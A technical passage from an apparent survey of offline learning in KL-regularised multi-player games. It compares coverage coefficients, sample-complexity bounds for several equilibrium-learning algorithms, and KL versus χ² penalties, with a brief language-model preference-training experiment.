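In Cui and Du's two games, the data contain three joint actions equally often, and the missing one, (a₂, b₁), has an infinite density ratio. Suppose again that every candidate reward is the sum of a row term and a column term. The error at the missing joint action is then the error at (a₁, b₁) plus the error at (a₂, b₂) minus the error at (a₁, b₂). Its square is at most three times the sum of those three squared errors, and the sum of the squared errors is three times their average on the data. So D² is 9 at the missing joint action and 3 at each of the others.

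The reduction can be much larger with many players. For example, a game might have ten players with five actions each, uniform data, and rewards that are sums of pairwise interactions between the player and each opponent. The nine pairwise tables have 225 entries, but some are redundant, and 185 numbers are enough to describe any such reward function. D² is at most 185 at every joint action, while the largest density ratio can reach 9,765,625. The bound on D² holds for any joint policy, even if all ten players change their policies at once, so it requires neither a reference policy nor C_shift.

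D² can also be larger than a density ratio. If Q contains every possible reward table, D² equals 1/μ(x, a), and its average under π is the sum of the density ratios over all outcomes instead of their maximum. For ten players and uniform data, the sum is 9,765,625 for every policy, although C_ref for a uniform reference is 5.

Zhao and colleagues prove that neither measure bounds the other up to a constant factor. In one of their examples, the average of D² exceeds the density ratio by a factor on the order of the number of features. In another, the reward of the third of three actions is the sum of the rewards of the other two. If one in a thousand records contains the third action and the rest are split equally between the other two, a policy that always plays the third has a density ratio of 1,000, but D² for that action is about 4.

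When rewards are linear in known features φ(x, a), D² is at most φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data distribution. The learner can estimate Σ from the records. In the pairwise game, Σ is a 185-by-185 matrix, and estimating it takes about a thousand records, up to a constant factor, rather than the 160 million needed to see every joint action. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues mention heuristic approximations.

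A coverage coefficient that uses D² can still be circular. *Beyond Pessimism* and *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* average D² over unilateral deviations from the equilibrium, so their coefficients depend on an unknown policy. One could instead average over deviations from the reference policy, or use the largest D² over all joint actions if that is small enough.

If two candidates agree everywhere on the data but differ at an unseen joint action, the definition should count that difference as infinite. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* instead leaves such pairs out of the maximum and sets D² to 0 if no pairs remain. If Q contains only the reward functions of Cui and Du's two games, this convention makes D² 0 everywhere, even though no amount of data can distinguish the games.

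A small D² is also only as reliable as the choice of Q. In Cui and Du's example, the model with row and column terms predicts a missing reward of 0.5, which is wrong in both games, and the mistake could not be detected from the records.

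## How do the constants turn into a bound on the learned equilibrium?

Chen and Zhang obtain their guarantee from a simple algorithm with no penalty for uncertainty. It estimates each player's reward function by least squares, then computes and returns an exact regularised Nash equilibrium of the game with those estimated rewards. They call it GANE (General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium) in their paper on general-sum games and ROPE (Regularized Offline Potential Equilibrium) in their paper on fast rates. TheRO​PE paper applies it to α-potential games, in which a single function nearly tracks every player's incentives. The proofs in both papers follow the same steps.

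### Why the first-order errors cancel

Fix a context and let π̂ be the learned policy. Let V̂_i be player i's regularised payoff when the estimated rewards replace the true ones. Write V_i† and V̂_i† for the highest true and estimated payoffs that player i can get against the learned opponents. What player i could really gain by deviating is then

V_i† − V_i(π̂) = [V̂_i† − V̂_i(π̂)] + [V_i† − V̂_i†] + [V̂_i(π̂) − V_i(π̂)].

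From left to right, the brackets are the optimisation gap, the best-response error and the on-policy error. The optimisation gap is zero because π̂ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. The other two depend on the reward error averaged over the opponents' actions,

e_i(a_i) = E[Z_i(a_i, a_−i)], with a_−i drawn from π̂_−i.

The KL penalty is the same in V̂_i(π̂) and V_i(π̂), and the players act independently, so the on-policy error equals the average of e_i under π̂_i.

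For the best-response error, recall that the value of a regularised best response is (1/η)·log Σ_a π^ref(a)·e^(ηq(a)), where q(a) is the average reward for action a. The derivative of this value with respect to q(a) is the probability that the best response plays a. Moving from the estimated rewards to the true ones subtracts e_i(a) from each q(a). To first order, the value therefore changes by minus the average of e_i under π̂_i, which cancels the on-policy error. What remains is a second-order term, half of η times a variance of e_i, so

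V_i† − V_i(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·max over a_i of e_i(a_i)².

Suppose a player's reference policy is a fair coin, η = 1, and both actions have a true mean reward of 0.5, but the estimate for action B is 0.1 too high. The learned policy plays B 52.5 per cent of the time, so the on-policy error is 0.0525. The estimated value of the best response is too high by 0.0512. The difference, 0.00125, is the most the player could gain by deviating. If the reward error were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the possible gain would be a hundred times smaller.

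In the paper on fast rates, Chen and Zhang credit this cancellation partly to the potential structure, but the proof for ROPE never uses α. In their general-sum paper, they correctly attribute the cancellation to the players acting independently and each playing a best response in the estimated game.

An approximate equilibrium also suffices. If player i could still gain ε_i in the estimated game, then KL(π̂_i ‖ best response) = η·ε_i. By Pinsker's inequality, the uncancelled first-order error is at most √(2η·ε_i)·max|e_i|, and hence at most ε_i + (η/2)·max e_i². The true gain is therefore at most 2ε_i + η·max e_i². An imperfect solver loses a factor of two but keeps the fast rate, provided it returns a product policy.

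### From the squared error to a number of records

The error e_i is an average over the learned opponents, and least squares controls errors only under the data. Chen and Zhang connect them in three steps, with contexts averaged over ρ:

max e_i² ≤ max E_π̂[Z_i²] ≤ C_shift·max E_ref[Z_i²] ≤ C_shift·C_ref·E_μ[Z_i²].

Each maximum is over player i's action, and the subscript gives the opponents' policy. The first step holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The next step replaces the opponents' learned policy with the reference policy. In the final step, player i always chooses the action with the largest error while the others follow the reference policy. This is a unilateral deviation from the reference policy, so C_ref covers it.

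For observed rewards between 0 and 1, the fast-rates paper bounds the least-squares error E_μ[Z_i²] by 30·log(2|Q|/δ)/n, where |Q| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. Dividing δ among the players and adding up their gains gives

Gap(π̂) ≤ 15·m·η·C_shift·C_ref·log(2m|Q|/δ)/n.

The table gives the number of records needed for a regularised gap of 0.1 when C_ref = 5, |Q| is a million, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.5.

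| Players | C_shift | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 57,000 |
| 5 | 7.4 | 265,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 6.7 million |
| 20 | 13,400 | 2.1 billion |

Going from three players to ten multiplies the number of records required by 118. C_shift accounts for a factor of 33 and the number of players for 3.3. The factor of 3.3 appears because the gap is the sum of the players' gains, so a target of 0.1 allows each of ten players an average gain of only 0.01. If we instead allow an average gain of 0.033 per player, as in the three-player case, ten players need about 2 million records.

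The constant 15 is larger than necessary. *Beyond Pessimism* proves its own least-squares bound from standard concentration inequalities, and repeating those steps for rewards between 0 and 1 replaces 30 with about 7.3, which would divide every figure in the table by four. But a million candidates is a small class. In the earlier example, where each of ten players has a reward made of nine pairwise tables, log|Q| is 518, and the ten-player figure rises to 177 million.

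### How much of the exponential factor is necessary?

The proof loses a lot in its opening step. The gap depends on the square of an average error, but the proof replaces it with the average squared error, which is larger because positive and negative errors no longer offset each other. Let w be the density ratio of the learned opponents to the reference. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applies directly to the average error:

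e_i(a_i)² = (E_ref[w·Z_i])² ≤ E_ref[w²]·E_ref[Z_i²].

Applied to the average squared error, the same inequality gave only a 1/√n rate. Here its constant multiplies the squared error itself, so the 1/n rate survives. Since w is a product of independent ratios, the earlier bound for one opponent gives

E_ref[w²] ≤ C_avg, where C_avg = [(e^η + 1)²/(4e^η)]^(m−1).

C_avg can replace C_shift in the final bound. With η = 0.5, the number of records required falls from 6.7 million to 130,000 for ten players, and from 2.1 billion to about 500,000 for twenty.

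| η, with nine opponents | C_shift | C_avg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 8,103 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 66 million | 2,460 |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^14 |

When η is small, C_avg is about e^(η²(m−1)/4), so the exponent grows with the square of η. With 100 opponents and η = 0.1, C_shift is about 22,000 and C_avg is 1.28.

C_avg still grows exponentially with the number of players, and a simple game shows that a better proof would not remove this growth. In this game, the data come from the reference policy. Each opponent gets 1 for a favourite action and 0 otherwise, and the learner knows these rewards. If the reference probability of the favourite is 1/(1 + e^η), an opponent plays it half the time in equilibrium, and E_ref[w²] equals C_avg.

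Player 1 chooses between A and B, each with reference probability one half. B has an average reward of 0.5. A has an average reward of either 0.5 + s·w or 0.5 − s·w, where w depends on the opponents' actions, and the learner does not know which sign is right. Under the data, the average squared difference between A's two possible rewards is proportional to s²·C_avg, so the learner cannot reliably tell them apart when s is about 1/√(n·C_avg). In equilibrium, the sign changes A's average reward by s·E_ref[w²], or about √(C_avg/n). The learner must give the same answer in both cases, and in one of them player 1 can gain an amount of order η·C_avg/n.

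This lower bound applies once n is large enough to keep the rewards between 0 and 1. C_ref is 1 + e^η in this game for any number of players, so it cannot account for the exponential growth. The dependence on C_avg is inherent to the problem, but the amount by which C_shift exceeds C_avg is an artifact of the proof.

The hard game needs a reward that depends on all the opponents at once. If the learner knows that rewards are sums of pairwise interactions, the earlier bound on D² under uniform data can replace both constants. For m players with five actions each, that bound is 5(4m − 3), or 185 for ten players. It grows only linearly with the number of players and doesn't depend on η.

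The single-agent case, which is a game where only one player has a choice, also gives some support for the remaining factors in the bound. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) cites a lower bound of order η·C·log|Q|/n for one learner, where C is the density ratio of the optimal regularised policy to the data. Growth with η, coverage and the logarithm of the class size is therefore unavoidable in general. The paper also cites an upper bound of order η·D²·log|Q|/n, which has no exponential factor because it assumes coverage of the optimal policy instead of the reference.

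### What a correlated output loses

GANE needs an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, which can be infeasible to compute. Chen and Zhang avoid this with GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), the algorithm described earlier that returns a mixture of the joint policies from all its steps. After T steps, the mixture is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, with a gap of at most order

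m·η·log T/T + m·√(C_shift·C_ref·log(|Q|/δ)/n),

up to logarithms and a smaller term of order 1/n.

The first part, the optimisation error, is at most 2mη(1 + log T)/T, which is 0.024 for three players, η = 0.5 and a thousand steps. The statistical error falls only as 1/√n because the mixture is correlated and the cancellation fails.

The traffic light example shows why. Suppose the learned policy follows the light, so that exactly one driver goes, and the estimated rewards are 0.1 too high whenever exactly one driver goes and correct otherwise. The on-policy error is then 0.1. A driver who ignores the light acts independently of the other, so exactly one driver goes only half the time, and the estimated value of deviating is too high by 0.05. The two errors therefore differ by 0.05. If the reward error shrinks to 0.01, the difference shrinks to 0.005, a tenfold reduction instead of the hundredfold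 one in the independent case.

With the same constants as before, the statistical term for three players takes about 27 million records to fall to 0.1, compared with 57,000 for GANE. For ten players, it takes about 11 billion.

The slower rate comes from averaging the policies to avoid a hard computation. It isn't a limit on how well data can identify a coarse correlated equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, so GANE's output already meets the weaker standard at the 1/n rate. Chen and Zhang instead attribute the slower rate to correlation in the equilibrium.

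### What the potential structure adds

An α-potential game has a function Φ of the joint policy. When one player changes policy, the change in that player's payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most α. If all players share one reward, Φ can be that reward minus the KL penalties, and α is 0. The players can then find an equilibrium by jointly increasing Φ, which avoids the general hardness result.

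Chen and Zhang note that every finite game is an α-potential game for a large enough α, but this is often uninformative. In matching pennies, one player gets 1 if two coins match and the other gets 1 if they differ. Starting from any outcome, the player with 0 can switch and gain 1. After four such switches, the players are back where they started and have gained 4 in total, while Φ has not changed. So α must be at least 1. A guarantee that allows a gap of mα = 2 is then vacuous, since two players can never gain more than 2 in plain reward.

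Their algorithm for these games is OPMD (Offline Potential Mirror Descent), which uses the mirror descent update described earlier with β = γ/(η + γ), where γ is the step size. Each new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the current policy and the current regularised best response, with weight β on the best response. Because OPMD returns the policy from a single random step, its output is a product policy, so the errors can cancel as they do for GANE. The expected gap is at most of order

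m√m/√T + mα + m·η·C_shift·C_ref·log(|Q|/δ)/n.

The theorem requires T ≥ n² steps to bring the optimisation error down to the statistical rate. In the three-player example, which has n = 57,000 records, that is about 3.2 billion steps.

The m√m/√T term also leaves out a factor of 4(η + γ)/(γ·ν_min), where ν_min is the smallest probability that any reference policy gives to an action. With η = 0.5, γ = 1/6 and five equally likely actions, this factor is 80. It multiplies the error, so reaching a fixed error takes 80² = 6,400 times as many steps. If the rarest action has a probability of 0.001, the factor is 16,000. The proof also assumes that no learned policy gives an action a probability below ν_min, although a regularised policy can go below it by a factor of up to e^η.

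Following the proof step by step also gives a bias term in which α is multiplied by a factor containing 1/ν_min, which the theorem's mα leaves out. The proof also requires the estimated game to be an α-potential game. This does not follow from the true game being one, because reward errors on rarely seen joint actions can break the potential structure. In a cooperative game, the learner can prevent this by fitting a single reward function for all the players, which makes α exactly 0 in the estimated game.

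In that cooperative case, a more careful count removes both T ≥ n² and ν_min. With a step size of at most 1/(m − 1), each update raises Φ by at least 1/(2γ) times the summed KL divergences between the players' new and old policies. Φ can rise by at most 1 in total. The old policy, the new policy and the best response all lie on one exponential path, so the divergence from the old policy to the best response is at most e^(2η)/β² times the divergence of the update. Summing over steps, the average optimisation gap is at most

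2γ·e^(2η)/(η·β²·T).

For three players with η = γ = 0.5, the optimisation gap is about 22/T after T steps. Using an approximate equilibrium adds only twice this gap to the error, so about 4,400 steps keep the added error below 0.01, however rare some actions are. In general, T need only grow in proportion to n.

### Zero-sum games and stability

For two-player zero-sum games, *Beyond Pessimism* reaches the 1/n rate without C_shift. The algorithm again solves the regularised game with least-squares rewards, but the proof compares the learned equilibrium π̂ with the true equilibrium π*.

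KL regularisation makes each player's payoff strongly curved, so a small change in the rewards can move the equilibrium only a little. The size of the move depends on the reward errors under the learned policies, which would normally bring back the distribution shift. To remove it, the proof writes each learned policy as the true equilibrium policy plus a difference. The reward error then produces one term in which both players' differences appear. One player's gain is the other's loss, so this term enters with opposite signs for the two players and cancels. Only errors against an opponent who plays the true equilibrium remain. If 𝓔 is the largest such error, averaged over the opponent's actions, then

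‖π̂_1 − π_1*‖₁ + ‖π̂_2 − π_2*‖₁ ≤ 2η·𝓔,

in that paper's scaling, where payoffs range from −1 to 1.

The loss is proportional to the square of this distance and of 𝓔, so the gap is of order (η + η³)·C*·log(|Q|/δ)/n. Here C* is the D²-version of the equilibrium-anchored coefficient. The table converts the proof's constants to rewards between 0 and 1 and compares them for two players. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the product of the coverage coefficient and the squared error under the data.

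| η | With C_shift: η·e^η | With C_avg | Stability argument: 4η + 5η³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 9 |
| 5 | 742 | 188 | 645 |
| 10 | 220,000 | 55,000 | 5,040 |
| 20 | 9.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 40,080 |

The stability argument is better only when regularisation is weak. It also relies on C* instead of C_ref.

The paper also replaces the exact solver with self-play. Both players' final policies converge to the estimated equilibrium, so they don't need to be averaged and there is no correlation to worsen the rate. The optimisation error is at most 24η/√(T + 1), so for η = 0.5 about 58,000 self-play steps bring it below 0.05. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the 1/n rate to games with several steps.

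Earlier work on the same regularised games used pessimism and achieved only a 1/√n rate. As *Beyond Pessimism* summarises it, the method of Ye and colleagues (2024) lowers the payoff estimate until it is a safe lower bound. The player's loss then splits into five terms. Four are at most zero, and the last is the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true payoff when the player follows the true equilibrium policy. That shortfall is proportional to the uncertainty, so an uncertainty of 0.01 can add about 0.01 to the loss, whereas it would add only about 0.0001 if the shortfall scaled with the square of the uncertainty.

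Pessimism isn't inherently slow, since the single-agent upper bound of order 1/n cited above comes from a pessimistic method. The 2025 guarantee of Wu and colleagues for general preferences, described earlier, already had a 1/n rate without pessimism, although *Beyond Pessimism* presents its own result as the first pessimism-free guarantee for KL-regularised games, to its authors' knowledge.

General-sum games lack the cancellation between opposing players, but they have a similar stability when regularisation is strong enough. Take two sets of policies, and let d be the largest total variation distance between them for any one player. Switching from one set to the other changes the average reward of each of player i's actions by at most (m − 1)·d, so the difference between two actions' rewards changes by at most 2(m − 1)·d. In a policy of exponential form, no event's probability can change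 by more than a quarter of the largest change in the difference between two exponents. Player i's best responses to the two sets therefore differ by at most

η(m − 1)·d/2.

If η(m − 1) is below 2, the best-response map is a contraction: it always brings two sets of policies closer together, so the regularised equilibrium is unique. This agrees with the earlier example, in which two drivers choosing a side of the road have a single equilibrium for η up to 2.

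The learner can find this equilibrium by repeatedly replacing every player's policy with its best response. When η(m − 1) is below 1, which for ten players requires η below 0.11, each round at least halves the distance to the equilibrium, so twenty rounds reduce it by a factor of at least a million. GANE then needs neither a special solver nor a potential function.

The contraction also keeps the learned equilibrium close to the true one. The same calculation with reward errors included gives a distance of at most

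(η/2)·𝓔 / (1 − η(m − 1)/2)

for each player, where 𝓔 again measures errors only against opponents who play the true equilibrium. A guarantee could therefore use C* without C_shift, as in zero-sum games. But there is little left to save in this range. When η(m − 1) is below 1, C_shift is less than e, or 2.72, and C_avg is less than 1.28.

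## How strong should the regularisation be?

A learner can hold the shift constant e^(η(m−1)) fixed by strengthening the regularisation as the number of players grows. With η = 1/(m−1), C_shift is e, or about 2.72, for any number of players. For C_ref = 5, a million candidate reward functions and δ = 0.05, the sample-size formula then gives about 45,000 records for ten players to reach a regularised gap of 0.1, and about 46,000 for a hundred players.

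This removes the exponential growth, but it also makes the target easy to reach. Leaving the reference policy raises a player's regularised payoff by at most η/8, so the reference policy has a regularised gap of at most mη/8 even with no data. For ten players and η = 1/9 that is 0.14, so the 45,000 records improve the guarantee only from 0.14 to 0.1. With fewer than about 32,000 records, returning the reference policy unchanged would give a better guarantee. A target of 0.01 takes about 450,000 records.

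### From the regularised gap to plain reward

Let U_i be player i's expected reward without the KL charge. If player i deviates from the learned policy π̂ to π_i′, the gain in plain reward is

U_i(π_i′, π̂_−i) − U_i(π̂) = [V_i(π_i′, π̂_−i) − V_i(π̂)] + (1/η)·[KL(π_i′ ‖ π_i^ref) − KL(π̂_i ‖ π_i^ref)].

The first bracket is the gain in regularised payoff, which the guarantee controls. The last divergence is never negative, so dropping it can only increase the right side. Therefore

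plain gain ≤ regularised gain + KL(π_i′ ‖ π_i^ref)/η.

The last term allows for any gain from deviating that the KL penalty might offset. If the reference plays five actions equally often, a deviation that always plays one of them has a divergence of log 5, or 1.61. With η = 1/9, the term is 1.61/η, or 14.5. Rewards never exceed 1, so the guarantee gives no useful bound on the gain from such a deviation.

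The loss can also be real. Suppose each of ten players has five actions and gets 1 for a favourite action and 0 for any other. At the exact regularised equilibrium for η = 1/9, each player chooses the favourite 22 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent under the reference. The regularised gap is zero, but every player could gain 0.78 by always playing the favourite.

The guarantee is more informative for deviations close to the reference. Returning to the reference has a divergence of zero, so a player who does so alone can gain no more plain reward than the regularised gap. If a player instead raises one action's probability from the reference's 20 per cent to 22 per cent, the allowance is 0.011. This is a modest improvement on the obvious limit of 0.02, which is the most reward that moving two percentage points of probability away from the reference can add. For shifts of four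 points or more, the obvious limit is tighter.

A developer may also want the regularised payoff for its own sake. Chen and Zhang call KL regularisation a functional requirement in training language models, where it keeps the model near a trusted starting point. If the penalty reflects a real harm from moving away from that point, the regularised gap is the right measure and the allowance doesn't matter. If the penalty serves only to make learning from fixed data possible, the right measure is the plain reward.

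### What weaker regularisation costs

With five equally likely actions, an allowance of 0.1 requires η = log 5/0.1, or about 16. This figure is somewhat too cautious. If the best action pays Δ more than each of the other four, a regularised best response leaves the player a plain gain of

4Δ / (e^(ηΔ) + 4).

For η above 1.7, the largest remaining gain at an exact regularised equilibrium, under any arrangement of rewards, is about 0.72/η. An η of 7.2 is therefore enough to keep the gain below 0.1.

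Both values are far beyond the range in which the e^η bound is useful. With ten players, each increase of 1 in η multiplies C_shift by 8,103. Once η passes log 5, about 1.6, the cap of 5 on each opponent's ratio is the tighter bound. The nine opponents then contribute 5^9, and multiplying by C_ref = 5 gives 5^10 = 9,765,625. This is the coefficient for covering every joint policy, so neither regularisation nor restricting attention to unilateral deviations improves the guarantee any longer.

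The same cap is harmless with two players because the product is only 25. Allowing half of a plain gain of 0.1 for bias and half for estimation error gives η = 32 and requires about 4.4 million records.

A reference policy that gives high probability to the action with the highest estimated reward, q_max, also helps, however many players there are. Let p be that probability. The normalising constant Z is at least p·e^(ηq_max), so no action's ratio can exceed 1/p, whatever η is. If p is 0.9 for each of nine opponents, the joint ratio is at most (1/0.9)^9, or 2.6. The divergence of always playing that action is only 0.105, so η ≈ 1 is enough to reduce the allowance for it to 0.1. The data still have to cover the unlikely actions. If the other four actions share the remaining 10 per cent equally, C_ref is 40 even when the data come from the reference. Whether the reference favours the right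 action also depends on what the opponents learn to do, so the learner can check this only after computing the equilibrium.

### The fast rate does not carry over to plain reward

For a player with A equally likely reference actions, the bias is at most log A/η. The statistical error is at most ηK/n, where K collects the coverage constants and logarithms. If K were fixed, the sum would be smallest at

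η = √(n·log A/K), where it equals 2·√(K·log A/n).

The best η grows with the size of the dataset, and the total error falls like 1/√n. A learner evaluated on plain reward therefore loses the fast rate even with the best η. The problem is worse in games with many players, because K grows exponentially with η until it reaches the cap.

For a single learner, the boundary between the two rates is known almost exactly. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* considers S contexts, A actions and a density ratio of at most C between the optimal regularised policy and the data. Up to logarithms, the smallest achievable regularised loss in the worst case is

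- ηSAC/n when η is below √(n/(SAC)),
- √(SAC/n) when η is above it.

With one context, five actions, C = 5 and n = 10,000 records, the boundary is at η = 20. The loss is about 0.0025η below the boundary and stays at about 0.05 above it. The boundary grows with √n, as does the best η for plain reward, so tuning η for plain reward brings it to the boundary, where the fast rate ends.

Forward KL, KL(π^ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's actions instead of the learned policy's. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves that it also permits a 1/n rate, and that the rate again falls to 1/√n when regularisation is weak.

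### The argument that KL is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the problem is the KL penalty itself. They study language models trained on fixed comparisons between pairs of answers and measure success by reward alone. Keeping the bias small requires weak regularisation, but under KL the density ratio can then grow exponentially in η. This can lead to overoptimisation, where the model moves most of its probability to answers that are rare in the data and whose rewards are overestimated.

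One proposed method penalises half a policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy plus its KL divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error under a policy is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error under the reference. The χ² term therefore penalises a policy for how unreliable its own reward estimate may be. KL has no such direct link to the estimation error. Not counting the penalty, the method's loss in reward against any comparison policy depends on how well the data cover that one policy.

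One of their examples has four actions. Under the reference, a safe action with reward 0.5 has probability 1/2, and two rare actions have probability 1/(2n) each. The fourth action has the remaining probability and reward 0. One rare action has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With n = 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14 per cent chance that neither rare action appears in the data, in which case the learner may guess wrongly. The table gives the plain loss from a wrong guess, compared with always playing the safe action, calculated from the exact form of each regularised policy.

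| η | Loss with KL | Loss with KL and χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| 13.8 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 31.6 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

At η = 31.6, the KL policy almost always plays the worthless rare action, while the mixed penalty keeps that action's probability below 1 per cent. But KL does reasonably well at η = log n ≈ 6.9, where its loss is close to 1/√n. This example shows that KL is sensitive to the choice of η. The claim that no choice works depends on a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix.

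Huang and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise texts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. They compared their method, χPO, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a KL-regularised policy directly to the preference comparisons. The penalty's weight is β = 1/η.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
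| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting (first row), the difference is within the noise of three training runs. KL fails badly when the penalty is ten times weaker, which fits the theory. The experiment used only one small model and one task, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

### Replies in defence of KL

In later work on bandits, Zhao and colleagues defend KL by changing the measure of success to the regularised loss and adding pessimism to the algorithm. They reach the 1/n rate when the data cover only the optimal regularised policy.

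The proof first bounds the loss by η times the average squared reward error under some policy between the optimal one and the learned one. This policy's exact position is unknown, so with ordinary least squares the data have to cover every possibility. Pessimistic estimates are too low for every action. Replacing the true rewards with these estimates shifts probability away from the actions whose rewards are most underestimated, so the average squared error is largest under the optimal policy, and the data only need to cover that policy.

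The result supports KL regularisation but weakens the case for omitting pessimism. For one learner, the comparable bound without pessimism has the factor η·e^η, while the pessimistic bound replaces e^η with the optimal policy's coverage. That coverage can also be large in the worst case over actions and contexts, but the optimal policy's density ratio is often much smaller than e^η.

The χ² penalty does better by the same measure. Zhao and colleagues proved a 1/n rate with no coverage coefficient and no pessimism for penalties with at least a fixed amount of curvature everywhere, which include χ² but not KL. Their result assumes that the reference policy generated the data. In their simulations, changing the reference policy affected the regularised loss under KL but made little difference under χ² once there were enough samples.

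These results are compatible with the criticism by Huang and colleagues, because a small regularised loss does not imply a small plain loss. A penalty strong enough to remove the coverage problem may do so by keeping the policy close to the reference, even when a much better action is available.

### What a χ² penalty would change in a game

Suppose each player pays 1/η times half the χ² divergence instead of the KL charge. Write w(a) = π(a)/π^ref(a) for the density ratio. A best response maximises

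Σ_a π(a)·q(a) − (1/(2η))·Σ_a π^ref(a)·(w(a) − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero, and not allowing negative probabilities, gives

w(a) = max{0, 1 + η·(q(a) − λ)},

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. If λ were below the smallest estimated reward, every ratio would exceed 1 and the probabilities would sum to more than one. With estimates between 0 and 1, λ is therefore at least 0, and every ratio is at most 1 + η. The mixed penalty obeys the same bound.

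For nine opponents and η = 1, the joint ratio is at most 2^9 = 512 under the χ² penalty, compared with 8,103 under KL. With η = 5 the bounds are 10 million and 3.5 × 10^19, and with η = 1/9 they are almost the same, at 2.6 and 2.7. The χ² bound still grows exponentially with the number of players, because (1 + η)^(m−1), like C_shift, is a product over the opponents.

There is another saving in the coverage of the deviating player. Under χ², raising an action's estimated reward by a small amount raises its probability by at most η·π^ref(a) times that amount. The argument that Zhao and colleagues use for one learner then bounds player i's regularised gain by

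(η/2)·Σ_a π_i^ref(a)·e_i(a)²,

where e_i is again the reward error averaged over the learned opponents. The KL proof has the largest e_i(a)² in place of this average. If the data come from the reference policy, the factor C_ref disappears, and for η = 1 the product of constants falls from 5 × 8,103 = 40,515 to 512.

Part of the advantage arises because both proofs use the largest ratio. The variance of w under the reference is at most η²/4, so the average squared ratio for nine opponents is at most (1 + η²/4)^9. For η = 1 this bound is 7.5, and the corresponding constant for KL, C_avg, is 8.7.

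The χ² penalty also has a larger bias. The allowance for always playing an action with reference probability p is (1/p − 1)/(2η), compared with log(1/p)/η under KL. With η = 1, these are 2 and 1.6 at p = 0.2, but 500 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. A χ² learner is therefore much slower to adopt a rare action, which protects against errors in the estimated reward but is a disadvantage when the estimate is right.

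Huang and colleagues extend their method to two-player games in which the players' answers compete and people's preferences may be circular. They first prove that covering an equilibrium is not enough here either. Every algorithm has a gap of at least 1/8 in one of two games, even though the data cover an equilibrium with a density ratio of at most 2. Cui and Du's games cannot be used to prove this because they lack the symmetry of a preference game, where swapping the two answers reverses the result.

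Their algorithm for these games repeats the χ²-regularised update in self-play, and its guarantee bounds the plain gap. The error has two parts. One is proportional to C/√n, where C is any chosen limit on the χ² divergence from the reference. The other is what a player loses because its response to the learned policy must stay within that limit. The guarantee is therefore useful if a nearly best response lies close to the reference, even when the data cover other deviations badly. It covers only two players, so it does not show how to avoid the product over opponents.

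### Regimes of η for ten players

The table again uses KL regularisation, with five equally likely reference actions per player and data from the reference policy. The record counts are for a regularised gap of 0.1, first with C_shift and then with C_avg, both capped at 5^9. The plain gain is the most one player could still obtain by deviating from an exact regularised equilibrium.

| η | C_shift, capped | Records with C_shift | Records with C_avg | Plain gain left | Meaning |
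|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 2.7 | 45,000 | 17,000 | 0.78 | Little better than the reference policy, whose regularised gap is at most 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 6.7 million | 130,000 | 0.71 | Learnable with the sharper constant, but still close to the reference |
| 1 | 8,103 | 1.2 billion | 1.3 million | 0.60 | Useful mainly if staying near the reference is itself a goal |
| 1.6 | 1.95 million | 470 billion | 47 million | 0.44 | C_shift reaches its cap, and its product with C_ref equals full joint coverage |
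| 7.2 | 1.95 million | 2.1 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 0.10 | Near-equilibrium in plain reward, but both constants have reached the cap |
| 16 | 1.95 million | 4.7 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 0.045 | The general allowance, log 5/η, falls to 0.1 |

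## What happens when the game has many steps or hidden information?

In a game with many steps, a player's policy affects both what happens now and which situations arise later. A small change in each opponent's policy can therefore add up to a large change in whole sequences of play.

### Density ratios over many steps

A Markov game lasts H steps and starts in a state s_1 drawn from a distribution ρ. When the players choose the joint action a_h in state s_h, each receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment draws the next state from P_h(· | s_h, a_h). A player's regularised payoff is the expected sum, over all steps, of its reward minus the KL penalty.

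A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and joint actions. Its probability under a joint policy π is

ρ(s_1) · ∏_h π_h(a_h | s_h) · ∏_h P_h(s_{h+1} | s_h, a_h).

Suppose player i keeps the same policy while the opponents switch from their reference policies to their learned ones. The initial-state and transition probabilities are the same before and after, so they cancel in the density ratio. What remains is a product over steps and opponents:

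∏_h ∏_{j≠i} π̂_{j,h}(a_{j,h} | s_h) / π^ref_{j,h}(a_{j,h} | s_h).

Each factor obeys the same kind of bound as in a one-round game, but the exponent now contains the value of an action over all the remaining steps. At step h there are H − h + 1 steps left, counting the current one. A player's regularised value lies between 0 and H − h + 1, because following the reference policy costs nothing and rewards are never negative. Each opponent's ratio at step h is therefore at most e^{η(H−h+1)}. Since H + (H−1) + … + 1 = H(H+1)/2, the ratio for the whole trajectory is at most

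e^{η(m−1)H(H+1)/2}.

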